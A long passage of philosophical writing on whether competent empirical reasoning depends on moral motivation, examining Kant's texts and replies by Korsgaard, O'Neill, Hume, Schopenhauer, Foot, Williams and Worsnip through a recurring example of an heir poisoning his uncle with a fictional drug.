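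Kant distinguishes three degrees of evil. A frail person adopts good maxims but is too weak to follow them. Someone whose heart is impure does his duty, but needs other incentives besides duty to get him to do it. A wicked person adopts maxims that put other incentives before the law. None of them rejects the law as a rebel would, and Kant thinks that no human being does. To do evil because it is evil would be devilish, and he says this does not apply to people. (The devils of *Toward Perpetual Peace* are not devilish in this sense either, since each merely wants to look after himself.)

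Kant uses simple algebra to make the point in a footnote. If *a* stands for good, what is not good can be 0, a mere absence of good, or −*a*, a positive opposition to it, just as someone who feels no pleasure may be indifferent or in pain. Kant says that if the moral law did not motivate us at all, a failure to be good would be a mere absence. Because it does motivate us, we can fail to follow it only by choosing something against it, so the failure is −*a*. On this account, the calculating being would be at 0 however many people it harmed, while a human poisoner would be at −*a*.

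So Kant would not have accepted a human poisoner as a case of competence without moral motivation. He would say that the poisoner has some respect for the moral law but puts his inheritance first. On this account, we cannot learn by comparing people whether empirical reasoning depends on moral motivation, because everyone has some moral motivation.

### Self-deception about one's own character

Kant did link evil with false beliefs on one subject. He says people deceive themselves about their own good and bad dispositions. If their actions happen to do no harm, they consider themselves justified, and they take credit for not having committed the offenses they see in others. They never ask whether they would have committed those offenses if their temperament, upbringing and circumstances had not kept them out of temptation. For example, a clerk who has never stolen cash may credit his honesty,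 when in fact he has never handled any. This is a mistake about the causes of one's own conduct, and therefore a failure of empirical reasoning.

This supports the dependence claim less than one might expect. Kant counts this dishonesty as part of the evil in human nature as a whole, so it is not specific to people with weak moral motivation. The clerk also deceives himself because he wants to think well of himself by a standard he accepts. A being that had never suspected there was a moral law would have no such reason to misjudge why it had not stolen. Conscience combined with self-love can therefore make a person reason worse about their own motives.

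### Where the texts strain against each other

In the preface to the *Groundwork*, Kant says that the command not to lie applies to other rational beings as well as humans. Would the moral law bind the most rational being in the world if that being had never suspected there was such a law? According to Kant, duty demands nothing of us that we cannot do. Such a calculating being can tell the truth when it is profitable, but not out of respect for the law, which in his view is what gives an action moral worth.

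Kant could avoid this difficulty if "rational beings" in the preface means beings whose reason can move them by itself. This reading also fits *Religion*, where only the predisposition to personality belongs to people as accountable beings. The authority claim would then cover fewer reasoners than it seems to, since it would exclude a being that was excellent at finding means but whose reason could not move it by itself. Readers guided by the third chapter of the *Groundwork* can reply that such a being would not really be an agent.

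Kant's texts are also in tension over what would be left of a person without moral feeling. At 6:400 he says that such a person would be morally dead and that his humanity would dissolve into mere animality. Similarly, he says in *Religion* that without the incentives that spring from freedom, a human being would be reduced to a merely animal being. Yet in the footnote to the same work, a being without personality keeps its reason and uses it excellently.

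Kant says that a human being who lost all moral feeling would sink into "mere animality." If he meant this literally, that person would also lose the power to reason, and something like the dependence claim would hold for human beings. But Kant describes both animality and humanity as forms of physical self-love, so he may mean only that inclination alone would move such a person, however clever he was. Kant gives no argument that the person would also become worse at working out causes and effects.

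## Does thinking itself commit a reasoner to the moral law?

In the third chapter of the *Groundwork* (4:446–448), Kant tries to show that if a being reasons, the moral law binds it. If he succeeds, the calculating being in *Religion* may be subject to the moral law even though it has never suspected that such a law exists. Scholars disagree about whether Kant later gave up the argument.

### From judging to the moral law

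Kant takes the steps in a different order, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A being that judges must regard its own reason as the author of the principles by which it judges. If it thought that some outside impulse was settling what it believed, it could not regard the result as a judgment of its reason.
2. A rational being with a will has practical reason, meaning reason that can bring things about. So it must regard its will as free too.
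3. If a being can act only under the idea that it is free, then every law that would bind a really free being also binds this one, for practical purposes.
4. A will is a kind of cause, and causes work according to laws. Nothing outside a free will gives it its law, so it must be a law to itself.
5. The only law a will can have without getting it from outside is to act on maxims that it can will as universal law. This is the categorical imperative.
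6. So the moral law binds every rational being that has a will.

This conclusion is the authority claim. To derive the dependence claim from it, we would need to add that every competent empirical reasoner has a will and that everyone the moral law binds has some disposition to follow it.

Most people feel free when they choose, but Kant did not base his argument for freedom on that feeling. *Freedom must be presupposed as a property of the will*, a commentary on these pages, gives two reasons. The feeling is evidence from experience, which Kant wanted to keep out of the foundations of morality, and at best it would prove something only about human beings.

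Kant had argued along similar lines in 1783, when he reviewed a book by the fatalist preacher Johann Heinrich Schulz. Wood (1996), in *Review of Schulz's Attempt at an introduction to a doctrine of morals*, suggests comparing Kant's verdict with the third chapter of the *Groundwork*, which Kant wrote shortly afterward. At 8:14 Kant says that even Schulz assumes, without admitting it, that his understanding can judge on grounds that are always valid, and that his judgments are not just effects of causes that might change tomorrow. Schulz therefore assumes the freedom to think. Kant adds that Schulz must likewise assume freedom of the will when he wants to do his duty and not be controlled by his instincts.

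Schulz has to assume that he is free to think as soon as he argues for fatalism, but he has to assume that his will is free only when he wants to do his duty. A fatalist who wanted nothing but his uncle's money might never have to make the second assumption. In the *Groundwork*, Kant tries to do without the condition that one wants to do one's duty by arguing that any rational being with a will must regard that will as free.

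### A being that judges and wills nothing

The claim about judging is plausible. Suppose a toxicologist believes that 40 units of ombrine are harmless, and then learns that someone has given her a pill that makes people believe this. She can no longer regard the belief as her own finding, so she goes back to the hospital records.

But she worries because the pill would have produced the belief whatever the records said. If the records had caused her belief, because she read them and counted the deaths, she would have no reason to distrust it, even if earlier events had determined every step. So a judging being has to regard itself as guided by evidence, but it need not regard itself as free from prior causes. Kant wanted the will to have freedom from prior causes. Pereboom (2026) explains in *Kant on Free Will* that Kant rejected the view that an action can be free if preceding natural conditions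 are its whole causal history.

The main objection is to the next step, from judging to willing. Even if judging requires a kind of spontaneity, meaning that the mind is active and does not just receive impressions, it does not follow that we are free when we act. Commentators associate this objection mainly with the Kant scholars Dieter Henrich, Karl Ameriks and Henry Allison.

A hypothetical being called Argus sees everything that happens in every hospital but has no body and no wants. It counts the patients who die at each dose of ombrine, notices when a clerk has miscopied a row, and works out that 160 units would be enough for a murder. It never acts on this knowledge. Like the toxicologist, Argus has to regard its conclusions as guided by evidence. But the categorical imperative governs which maxims a being acts on, and Argus has no maxims.

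Kant imagined something similar at 4:395, a creature whose instincts secure its happiness and whose reason only contemplates its good fortune. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, replies that this creature would need some grasp of practical reason to appreciate how well its nature works, because its nature works by finding the means to happiness. This may be right about appreciating a purpose, but Argus can predict a death just by knowing what ombrine does, without appreciating anything.

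A better reply is that Argus could not have beliefs about causes at all. O'Neill (1989), in *Reason and autonomy in Grundlegung III*, finds an argument for this in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. We can look at a house starting from the roof or the cellar, but we can't change the order in which we see a ship's positions as it moves downstream. According to Kant, we recognize an objective sequence of events, the kind that has a causal explanation, by the fact that its order is not up to us. O'Neill argues that we can understand an order as beyond our control only by contrast with cases where we have some control, so a being that controlled nothing could not tell the world from a dream. She concludes that we must be free agents to have any empirical knowledge.

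O'Neill's argument comes closer than any other in this debate to making causal reasoning depend on agency. Argus might not need the contrast between the house and the ship; for example, it might notice that some sequences recur in every hospital and others don't. But even if it needs the contrast, the argument requires only control over where one looks, which a cat has when it walks around a house. The contrast holds even if the cat's desires cause it to walk. This control doesn't require moral motivation either, since a poisoner has it as much as a physician does.

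Argus shows that judging alone does not commit a reasoner to the moral law. It is not a complete counterexample to the dependence claim, because competence includes choosing effective means, and a being with no ends doesn't choose any. If we give Argus a few wants and the power to act on them, it becomes much like the calculating being in *Religion*, and the dependence claim then turns on whether willing commits a reasoner to the moral law.

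### What kind of law does a free will need?

Korsgaard uses an example to support the claim that we must act under the idea of freedom. In it, you know that a device in your brain will determine all your thoughts today. You decide to work, then realize that the device made you decide this. You rebel and decide to go shopping, but the device must have made you decide that too. You can never work out what to do by trying to outguess the device, so to do anything at all you have to ignore it and make up your mind.

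The same is true of a poisoner choosing between the wine and the soup. He can't just wait to see what his brain will do. He has to treat the choice as his to make, even if that is an illusion. O'Neill points out that Kant has not ruled this out by this stage. But the poisoner does not have to assume that he could choose against all his desires, because he is only deciding how to satisfy one of them.

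This matters when Kant then says that a free will needs a law of its own. The poisoner might say that his law is to do whatever is to his own advantage, and that nobody imposed it on him. Kant's answer depends on what Korsgaard calls the Content Argument. Suppose we ought to keep our promises only because God commands it. Then the law about promises binds only those who must obey God. A law that binds every rational being cannot depend on another law in this way, so it can require only that our principles have the form of law, meaning that they hold universally. "Do whatever is to your advantage" fails this requirement if it binds only people who care about their own advantage.

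The Content Argument may show what the content of a law for all rational beings would have to be. But the poisoner was looking for a law for himself, and Kant has to explain why that law should also be a law for everyone else. Korsgaard acknowledges that Kant still needed to prove that the principles we should take as our laws are the ones we would take to be laws for anyone in our circumstances.

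O'Neill fills the gap by arguing that a person's desires are alien to him in Kant's sense, because they come and go and have natural causes. A will independent of everything alien is therefore also independent of its own desires, and can act only on principles that would hold for any rational agent. This conclusion follows if freedom means independence from one's desires. But neither the toxicologist nor the poisoner had to assume that kind of freedom to judge or choose.

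### Why Kant turned to the "fact of reason"

Kant was not satisfied with these pages either, and soon says that he seems to have argued in a circle. Korsgaard thinks he meant that we cannot conclude that the moral law is the law of our own will without assuming that it can move us to act, which he had not yet explained.

In 1785 Kant tried to solve this problem by looking for a purer kind of spontaneity. Our senses receive impressions, but reason produces ideas that experience could not supply, such as the idea of an uncaused first cause. Kant infers that as rational beings we must regard ourselves as belonging to a world beyond appearances. We must therefore regard ourselves as free, and so as subject to the moral law. Korsgaard objects that thinking about such ideas is theoretical work, so it doesn't show that we are free when we act. Argus could think about a first cause as well as anyone.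 She also notes that Kant still says at the end of the *Groundwork* that we cannot explain how pure reason can motivate us.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* three years later, Kant says that no deduction (his word for a proof that a principle has authority over us) can establish the moral law. He calls our awareness of the law a "fact of reason", which we cannot derive from prior knowledge, such as knowledge that we are free. We learn that we are free by being aware that we ought to do certain things, as in the gallows example.

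Many readers have thought that Kant gave up when he appealed to a "fact of reason". In *Rethinking Kant's Fact of Reason*, Ware (2014) reports that critics have called this appeal "foot-stomping" and "moralistic bluster". Ware defends it by tracing what people meant by a fact. When Robert Boyle experimented with his air pump in the seventeenth century, he claimed to have witnessed certain effects but not to know what caused them. Ware thinks Kant's fact is of this sort. Kant compares the philosopher to a chemist, and his imagined cases are experiments in which readers separate duty from happiness and find that they are aware of both.

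This answers the charge of dogmatism fairly well, because it gives readers something to check. But Ware also says that all rational beings would be aware of the moral law, and experiments on ordinary human judgment cannot establish that. A reader who finds this awareness in himself learns something about his own mind, and perhaps about other people's, but not whether the calculating being would find it too.

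Scholars dispute whether Kant reversed his argument between 1785 and 1788. Ware lists Ameriks, Allison and Korsgaard among those who think he did, and Henrich among those who see continuity. O'Neill conjectures that the fact of reason may be something reasoners construct rather than find, because the Latin word *factum*, which Kant uses in its German form, can mean something made or done. If so, Kant's books from those two years may be closer than they look, though O'Neill says showing this would take a lot of work on the texts.

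If Kant did reverse the argument, he no longer claimed to derive morality from thinking. An argument that begins with awareness of the moral law does not apply to someone who lacks that awareness, however well he reasons about doses. This fits the footnote in *Religion* about the calculating being.

Korsgaard thinks the best argument combines the *Groundwork* and the *Critique of Practical Reason*. She starts with the *Groundwork*'s claim that we have to act under the idea of freedom. She infers that we must regard all the principles of practical reason as binding, including the moral law and the requirement to take the means to our ends, which she thinks come from the same source. She then follows the *Critique* in arguing that if we must regard the moral law as binding, we must also believe that we can act on it, and therefore that we are free in the way that matters for action.

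Korsgaard's version avoids the problem with Argus because it starts from the fact that we have to act. It still relies on the link between choosing one's own law and choosing a law for everyone, which she says Kant had yet to prove. It would also establish only a limited claim about motivation. Korsgaard says that if an imperative binds us and we are aware of this, it is thereby capable of motivating us. But an imperative can be capable of motivating us without our being disposed to act on it.

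### Is the scoundrel free?

Kant argues that a free will acts by its own law, and that this is the moral law. It seems to follow that someone who breaks the moral law is not acting freely. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick pressed this objection in *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), arguing that Kant used "freedom" for two different things without noticing. He called one Good or Rational Freedom, which a person has to the extent that he acts as reason directs. He called the other Neutral or Moral Freedom, the power to choose between good and evil, which a person uses just as much when he chooses evil.

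Sidgwick says that Kant relies on Neutral Freedom to explain blame. Kant says that a thief could have chosen not to steal, and that even someone depraved from childhood is as responsible as anyone else, because his whole life expresses a free choice made outside time. But to show that reason can move us without desire, Kant relies on Good Freedom, and says that a free will is a cause that works according to unchanging laws of its own. On that view, physical causes produced the theft and the thief's free will played no part in it.

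Kant therefore has to choose between two views, and Sidgwick objects to both. If only moral action is free, the scoundrel is not responsible for what he does. If the scoundrel is also free, he expresses his true self in choosing a bad life as much as the saint does in choosing a good one, so Kant can't say that we realize our true selves by obeying the moral law, and his stirring appeals to freedom become "idle rhetoric".

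Kantians usually reply with a distinction that Kant set out in the *Metaphysics of Morals* in 1797. The will in the narrow sense (*Wille*) is practical reason, which gives the moral law, while the power of choice (*Willkür*) adopts maxims. When a man poisons his uncle for an inheritance, the law given by his own reason still forbids the murder. He is responsible for it because he freely adopted the maxim of killing for an inheritance through his power of choice.

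This is a good answer to the charge that Kant could not make the scoundrel responsible, although the wording of the *Groundwork* invites the charge. Korsgaard adds that by 1788 Kant thought wrongdoers also act on a law they have chosen, or at least allowed to govern them, which is the law of self-love. He no longer thought of them as driven by laws of nature. But she also says that nobody can put self-love before morality with full autonomy, so the choice to do so must be partly an effect of outside influences. This brings back some of Sidgwick's problem, because if outside influences explain what is bad about the poisoner's choice, it is less clear why we should blame him for it.

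The distinction also makes it harder to use Kant's argument to support the dependence claim, because it allows a person to give himself the moral law and freely choose not to follow it. So even if thinking did commit the poisoner to the law, that commitment would not be a disposition to follow the law. Kant believed that every human being has such a disposition, but he needed a separate claim about human nature to support that belief.

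### Reasons that others could follow

O'Neill's reading of the *Groundwork* avoids the jump from judging to willing because she thinks a single principle governs both. Kant says in the preface that theoretical and practical reason must ultimately share a principle, since there is only one faculty of reason. O'Neill proposes that this principle is the categorical imperative, which would make it the supreme principle of all reasoning.

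O'Neill begins by asking what gives any principle of reasoning its authority. A church, a government or a personal taste can't supply it, because each has authority only for people who already accept it. Nor can we appeal to something beyond all human thought, because we have no access to it. Thinkers must therefore discipline themselves by relying only on principles that anyone else could adopt, whatever their circumstances. O'Neill calls this a "merely negative strategy". It rules out some ways of thinking and acting but doesn't provide a procedure for working out what to think or do.

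Suppose a hospital clerk records 97 recoveries at 40 units because the hospital's patron sells ombrine. His principle is to believe whatever suits the patron, and it has no authority for anyone who doesn't already defer to him. Another clerk counts the patients who left the ward alive, and anyone could follow her reasoning. O'Neill stresses that others only have to be *able* to adopt the principle, so the second clerk's count is still well reasoned even if nobody believes it.

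If O'Neill is right, every competent reasoner already follows a principle that is also the supreme principle of morality. This falls short of the dependence claim, because a poisoner could follow the principle in his thinking as strictly as a physician does, without any moral motivation. His belief that 160 units will kill his uncle rests on a count that anyone could repeat. He keeps his notes secret, but a coroner who read them could follow every step. He is strict because a careless mistake might leave his uncle alive.

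O'Neill can reply that the poisoner applies the principle to only part of his reasoning. When he acts, his maxim is to kill for gain, which his victims could hardly share. If one principle governs all reasoning, it seems arbitrary for him to follow it in his empirical reasoning but not when deciding how to act.

But the poisoner has a reason to treat his beliefs and his conduct differently. A dose of 160 units kills the physician's patient as surely as the poisoner's uncle, so if the grounds for a belief about the dose persuade only one person, someone has probably made a mistake. The uncle's death, however, may suit the poisoner and not the uncle even if neither is mistaken about any fact. To show that the poisoner is reasoning badly, O'Neill would need an argument that people who want shareable grounds for their beliefs must also want shareable principles for their conduct. She does not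 claim that reasoners always live up to the principle. "Both evil and error are to be expected", she writes, and the poisoner seems to do evil without making an error.

In a passage that O'Neill quotes, Kant compares the verdict of reason to an agreement among free citizens, each of whom may object or even veto it. The poisoner can welcome every objection to his figures, because it might reveal an error in the dose, and still give his uncle no say in whether the poisoning goes ahead.

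## Why did Kant's critics say that a rational person can be wicked?

David Hume, Arthur Schopenhauer, Philippa Foot and Bernard Williams all thought that someone can be as wicked as the poisoner and still be rational, at least in one ordinary sense of the word. A Kantian would like to show that the poisoner is irrational because he gives his uncle no say. The critics were mainly attacking the authority claim. They disagreed little with Kant about the dependence claim, since he had himself written that the poisoner's precepts work as well as the physician's.

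Kant's later critics drew on the arguments of Hume, who died nine years before the *Groundwork* appeared. Hume was arguing against earlier philosophers who held that right and wrong are eternal relations that every rational being can grasp, but his arguments apply to Kant too.

### Hume on what reasoning can do

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume divides reasoning into demonstration, which compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and probable reasoning, which infers causes and effects from experience. He thinks neither kind moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone to find out how much he owes, but the total would not lead him to do anything if he didn't care about the debt. Reasoning about causes also directs impulses that it doesn't create. When we expect pain or pleasure from something, our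 aversion or desire spreads to whatever we discover to be its causes and effects.

Hume infers that reason cannot oppose a desire either, since only a contrary impulse could hold a desire back. If the heir hesitates before he pours the ombrine, fear or pity stops him. Hume says people think they are obeying reason in such cases because some desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, are calm enough to be mistaken for reason.

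Hume adds what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls the Representation Argument. A belief can be false because it represents things as being a certain way, but a passion, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, represents nothing and so cannot conflict with the truth. We may loosely call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if we are wrong about how to satisfy it, but then the mistake is in the belief. This is why Hume says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He says the same about ruining oneself to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, so he isn't recommending selfishness. He thinks reasoning cannot determine whether to pursue the saint's ends or the poisoner's.

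By this standard, an heir who wants his uncle's money and knows that a dose of 160 units is fatal has made no mistake. He would be mistaken if he thought that 10 units were enough, and he would lose interest in that dose once he learned the truth. Kant says much the same about rules of skill.

Hume does think reasoning requires a motive. He says we don't care what causes what if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect, so a person without passions might never study the hospital table. But greed would make someone study it as carefully as kindness would.

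Many philosophers find Hume's account of rationality too permissive. Pauer-Studer's *Instrumental Rationality Versus Practical Reason* (2007) discusses the economist Amartya Sen's example of a person who wants to cut off his toes. Using a sharp knife instead of a blunt one would be more effective, but it would not make his behavior rational as a whole. Pauer-Studer concludes that practical rationality includes reflecting on one's ends. She also thinks Kant went too far in the other direction by equating the rules of practical rationality with morality. A prudent man might examine his ends, decide to keep his toes, and still poison his uncle. The person in Sen's example is also no worse at judging which knives are sharp because he wants to cut off his toes.

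### Is vice a kind of mistake?

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume applies this account to morality. He argues that moral views do not come from reason alone, because they influence what people do and reason alone cannot. Externalists can resist this argument, because Hume observes only that people are often governed by their duties. This would also be true if reason discovered our duties and a common desire to be moral made us act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports heated debate about what Hume's main claims about morality mean and how he argues for them.

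In Hume's example, a man sees a fruit from far away, wrongly thinks it delicious, and then chooses the wrong way to reach it. Hume says reasoning about action can involve only these two kinds of error, and nobody would call the man wicked for making them. He adds that if such errors made actions wrong, a mistake about an apple would be as wrong as a mistake about a kingdom.

The man with the fruit in Hume's example reasons badly without being wicked. The example therefore refutes the view that vice consists in factual error, but it does not refute the dependence claim, which is that no one can reason well without moral motivation.

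Hume also challenges the claim that moral laws bind every rational mind. He says that knowing virtue is different from conforming the will to it, so anyone who makes this claim must show that knowing the laws would influence every well-disposed mind, however different from ours. He argues that we cannot prove this in advance, because we learn what causes what only from experience. Kant accepted part of this argument when he wrote that the most rational being in the world might never suspect that there was a moral law. But he would have rejected Hume's condition, because he thought we learn that the law binds us by being aware of it, not by predicting how minds will react.

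### The sensible knave

To test the dependence claim, we need someone who reasons well and has no moral motivation. Hume described such a person, the "sensible knave", in the conclusion of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He asks there whether people who care about their own happiness do best by practicing every moral duty. He thinks they obviously do in the case of virtues such as temperance and good manners, but the knave makes this harder to show for honesty about property.

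In *A 'Sensible Knave'?*, Pigden explains that "sensible" here mostly means intelligent or level-headed. The knave agrees that society would collapse if nobody respected property, and that honesty is usually the best policy. But he sees that his own secret theft would neither bring down society nor set a bad example. So he follows the general rule and takes advantage of the exceptions.

Suppose the knave manages an orphan's estate and could take 50 coins from it. If anyone found out, he would lose a position and reputation worth 1,000 coins to him. If the chance of discovery is 2 percent, his expected loss is 20 coins, so he steals. If it is 10 percent, his expected loss is 100 coins, so he leaves the money alone. An honest guardian never needs to estimate this chance. The knave's way of life therefore requires more skill in empirical reasoning than the honest man's, at least on this subject.

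Hume says that honest people often have the satisfaction of watching knaves give in to a large temptation and lose everyone's trust. Pigden replies that this shows only that overconfident knaves fail. Hume also says that people with honest natures dislike treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it. Pigden thinks this is close to a tautology, since having an honest nature means caring more about doing right than about money. Hume adds that peace of mind and a sense of integrity are very important to happiness, but Pigden points out that Hume's wording limits this claim to honest people who feel their importance. Hume himself admits that it would be difficult to find an answer that satisfies the knave.

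The dependence claim rules out people like the knave, though Hume offers no evidence that anyone is quite like him. In the same section, Hume says that every human being has some benevolence, even if it is perhaps too little to move a finger. Kant likewise thought that everyone has some respect for the moral law. But benevolence that can't move a finger is hardly a disposition to act, so Hume's view, unlike Kant's, leaves room for human beings without moral motivation.

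Hume thought that knavery could benefit a person only in matters of property. According to Pigden, Jane Austen saw that other vices can be beneficial too. In her novel *Persuasion*, Mr Elliot is ungrateful, greedy and deceitful without being unjust in Hume's sense, and he lives about as happily as many better men. He is good at reading people and knows what to say to stay in their favour. Readers can follow his schemes without finding him incoherent, which counts somewhat against the claim that such a person is inconceivable, although a fictional character can't show how people without scruples usually reason.

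### Schopenhauer on reasonable crimes

In his prize essay *On the Basis of Morality* (1840; English translation on Project Gutenberg), Schopenhauer argued against Kant that being reasonable is quite compatible with being vicious. He writes that people have always called a man reasonable if he is guided by thoughts and concepts rather than the impressions of the moment, and that such a man may follow the most unjust maxims. He adds that great, far-reaching crimes are possible only when reason and vice are combined. A swindler who robs a bank over ten years has to keep his false accounts consistent and resist spending the money too soon.

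Schopenhauer distinguishes reason, in this sense, from what he calls the understanding, which grasps causes and effects and which other animals share to some degree. He says cleverness and shrewdness depend on how well someone grasps causal connections. Empirical reasoning as defined here draws on both faculties. He thinks neither makes anyone virtuous, because virtue depends on what motivates a person.

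He also wrongly claims that nobody before Kant thought to identify virtuous conduct with reasonable conduct. Hume had already complained that most moral philosophy, ancient and modern, treated people as virtuous only so far as they followed reason. Ordinary usage is also weak evidence against the authority claim, because Kant could agree that we call careful schemers reasonable and still hold that their maxims violate a law of reason.

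Schopenhauer has a better objection to the idea that reason alone could lead people to the moral law. He asks why an egoist would look for a law to restrain his will. Something moral would have to move him first, yet Kant wanted reasoning itself to be the source of morality. Kant conceded in *Religion* that reasoning alone could not invent the law.

Schopenhauer also objects that we know reason only in human beings, so speaking of "rational beings" in general is like speaking of heavy beings that are not bodies. If he is right, neither he nor Kant has grounds for saying what other kinds of reasoners could be like, and his remarks about reasonable criminals support a conclusion only about people.

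Schopenhauer notes that "unreasonable" and "noble-minded" often go together too, as when someone gives a needy man money that the giver will need even more urgently tomorrow. *Why Morality and Practical Rationality Must Conflict* argues further that truly moral action entails a disposition to fail at means-end rationality. Schopenhauer's example does not show this. If the giver's aim is to relieve the needy man today, giving him the money is an effective way to do it. The giver may be imprudent, but he has made no mistake about cause and effect.

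### Foot's comparison with etiquette

In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Foot compared moral requirements with rules that nobody takes to be laws of reason. Etiquette requires people to answer a third-person invitation in the third person. Unlike a hypothetical imperative, the rule still applies to a guest who finds it silly. Rules of etiquette, like those of a club, are therefore categorical in a weak sense, but the guest may have no reason to follow them.

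Those who think morality is different have to explain how. Foot took them to mean that moral considerations give everyone a reason to act, which she denied. In the passage that Worsnip quotes, she says that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She thinks he need not be irrational either, because she takes irrational actions to be those that defeat the agent's own purposes.

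Foot's comparison shows two meanings of the claim that morality has authority. She accepts that moral requirements apply to the heir whatever he wants, but denies that they must give him a reason to spare his uncle.

Worsnip objects that Foot uses "irrational" in two senses. She assumes that if everyone had reasons to be moral, immorality would be irrational, which is plausible only if being irrational means failing to respond to one's reasons. But to show that immorality need not be irrational, she points out that a wicked man might not frustrate his own ends, which concerns the coherence of his attitudes. The objection is sound, though it doesn't show that her conclusion is false. Worsnip adds that opponents of universal moral reasons must explain how a fact could create a requirement without creating a reason. Foot could reply that rules of etiquette do this, so the dispute would depend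 on whether morality is like etiquette.

John McDowell gave a different answer in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978). He agreed that someone who sees no reason to act morally need not be irrational, but denied that moral requirements are therefore hypothetical. Two dinner guests, for example, might notice that an old man has gone quiet while others tease him. One changes the subject to spare him, and the other goes on eating. Foot could say that they see the same situation, and that only the first wants to help. McDowell would say that the first guest sees the situation differently, and that how she sees it is enough to explain why she acts. He would accept that she wanted to help, but deny that someone could see the situation as she does and lack that desire.

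McDowell's reply makes lack of virtue partly a failure to see something, but it doesn't commit him to the dependence claim, because the failure need not include a mistake about causes. The second guest may predict as accurately as the first that the old man will leave early and refuse the next invitation, yet miss that the man's distress calls for help. Some philosophers do argue, however, that people who don't share moral concerns cannot fully grasp concepts such as cruelty.

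### Williams on reasons and motives

In "Internal and External Reasons" (1981), Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a motive he has or could reach from his existing motives by sound deliberation. Sound deliberation includes getting the facts right. If the heir's bottle contains sugar water, he has no reason to pour it into the wine, even if he thinks it is ombrine. But he could correct every such error and still have no motive that sparing his uncle would serve.

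Suppose someone insists that the heir has a reason to spare his uncle anyway. Williams calls this an external reason, and Worsnip reconstructs his argument against it as follows:

1. A reason must be capable of explaining an action.
2. An external reason could explain the heir's sparing his uncle only if he came to believe that he had it, and this belief moved him.
3. Defenders of external reasons must therefore say that the heir would come to be moved if he deliberated rationally, whatever his motives were at the start.
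4. If he reached the new motive from an old one, the reason was internal after all.
5. If he did not, his deliberation produced a motive without starting from one, which Williams, following Hume, thinks impossible.

Williams allows us to call the heir cruel or selfish, but he thinks it is "bluff" to add that he is irrational.

Worsnip replies that "rational deliberation" is ambiguous too. If it only makes a person's attitudes coherent, defenders of external reasons need not claim that it would move the heir. If it includes responding to all of one's reasons, they can say that it would move him, and Williams cannot rule this out without assuming that there are no external reasons. This seems right, but it leaves both sides roughly where they began, and neither has to say that the heir misjudges the dose. Korsgaard answers Hume and Williams differently, by asking what it takes to pursue any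 end at all.

### How much depends on the word "irrational"

Worsnip thinks that much of the disagreement about whether immorality is irrational disappears once we separate incoherence from failure to respond to reasons. He imagines an assassin who intends to kill a woman in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If the assassin did not intend to use the cleaver, her attitudes would be incoherent. But this gives the assassin no reason to use it, and she could also become coherent by giving up the murder.

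Some Kantians want to show that wicked people are incoherent. Worsnip discusses Julia Markovits's argument that it is incoherent to value a means without valuing the more fundamental end it serves. On her view, someone who values flossing must also value healthy teeth, and therefore freedom from pain, himself, and finally humanity in general. Worsnip objects that we should be able to recognize incoherence without first deciding what there is good reason to value. For example, we can see that it is incoherent to believe both that all taxes are illegitimate and that sales taxes are legitimate, whatever we think of taxes. But a man who flosses and doesn't care about his teeth seems odd only because we assume that nothing else could make flossing worthwhile, and perhaps he just likes it. Similarly, an heir who values himself and not his uncle may be wrong about what matters without contradicting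 himself.

If Markovits were right, we could in principle persuade the sensible knave to be honest by reasoning from commitments he already has. If Worsnip is right, the knave may find nothing wrong with his conduct by his own standards, though we can still call him irrational.

Worsnip defends calling such people irrational by comparing them with a man who believes that the earth is flat and dismisses every scientist as part of a conspiracy. The man's beliefs fit together, but he is irrational because his evidence is decisively against them. Worsnip thinks that if the great suffering that eating meat contributes to is a decisive reason to stop, then someone who knows about the suffering but doesn't see it as a decisive reason fails in a similar way.

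This comparison might help a defender of the dependence claim if responding to evidence and responding to moral reasons were a single ability, because a person who couldn't do one would then be worse at the other. Worsnip doesn't argue that they are, and his own example suggests that a person can respond to evidence without responding to moral reasons, since the meat-eater is right about how much the animals suffer. The heir, too, can treat every death in the hospital records as evidence about the dose without treating any of them as a reason not to give it.

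## Can someone reason from ends to means without any moral commitment?

Hume and Williams assumed that we can ask what would serve a person's ends without asking whether he ought to have them. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) tries to show that this is a mistake. She observes that most philosophers accept that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and disagree only about whether it requires anything more. Few explain why it requires even that much. If her own explanation is correct, the heir already relies on something like a moral principle when he decides to pour the ombrine because it will kill his uncle.

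### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard's reasoning can be set out in seven steps:

1. To will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, which is more than wanting it.
2. A requirement can guide someone only if he could violate it.
3. So if someone wills an end, the requirement to take the means must hold even when he would rather do something else.
4. The bare fact that he is going to pursue the end cannot create such a requirement. He must regard the end as one he has a reason to pursue.
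5. So there must be some norm for ends, and not only for means.
6. Such a norm can come only from his own will, acting as a lawgiver.
7. A will that gives itself laws is committed to the categorical imperative.

An heir may want his uncle dead for years and do nothing about it without being irrational. But once he resolves to kill him, he has set himself to cause the death, and therefore to use whatever will cause it. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard stresses that only willing an end, not wanting it, makes it necessary to will the means.

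On Friday the heir has the bottle in his pocket. He still intends to kill his uncle that evening and knows this is his only chance, but he gets absorbed in a game of cards and lets the evening pass. He seems to have failed by his own standards, but according to Korsgaard, a follower of Hume cannot say so. If a person's end is whatever he wants most at the time, and his conduct shows what that is, then the heir's end on Friday was to play cards, and he took effective means to it. On this view, nobody could ever violate the instrumental principle, so it could not guide anyone. Rationalists before Kant treated the principle as a truth about what is rational, but Korsgaard thinks they could not explain why knowing this truth would get the heir to put down his cards.

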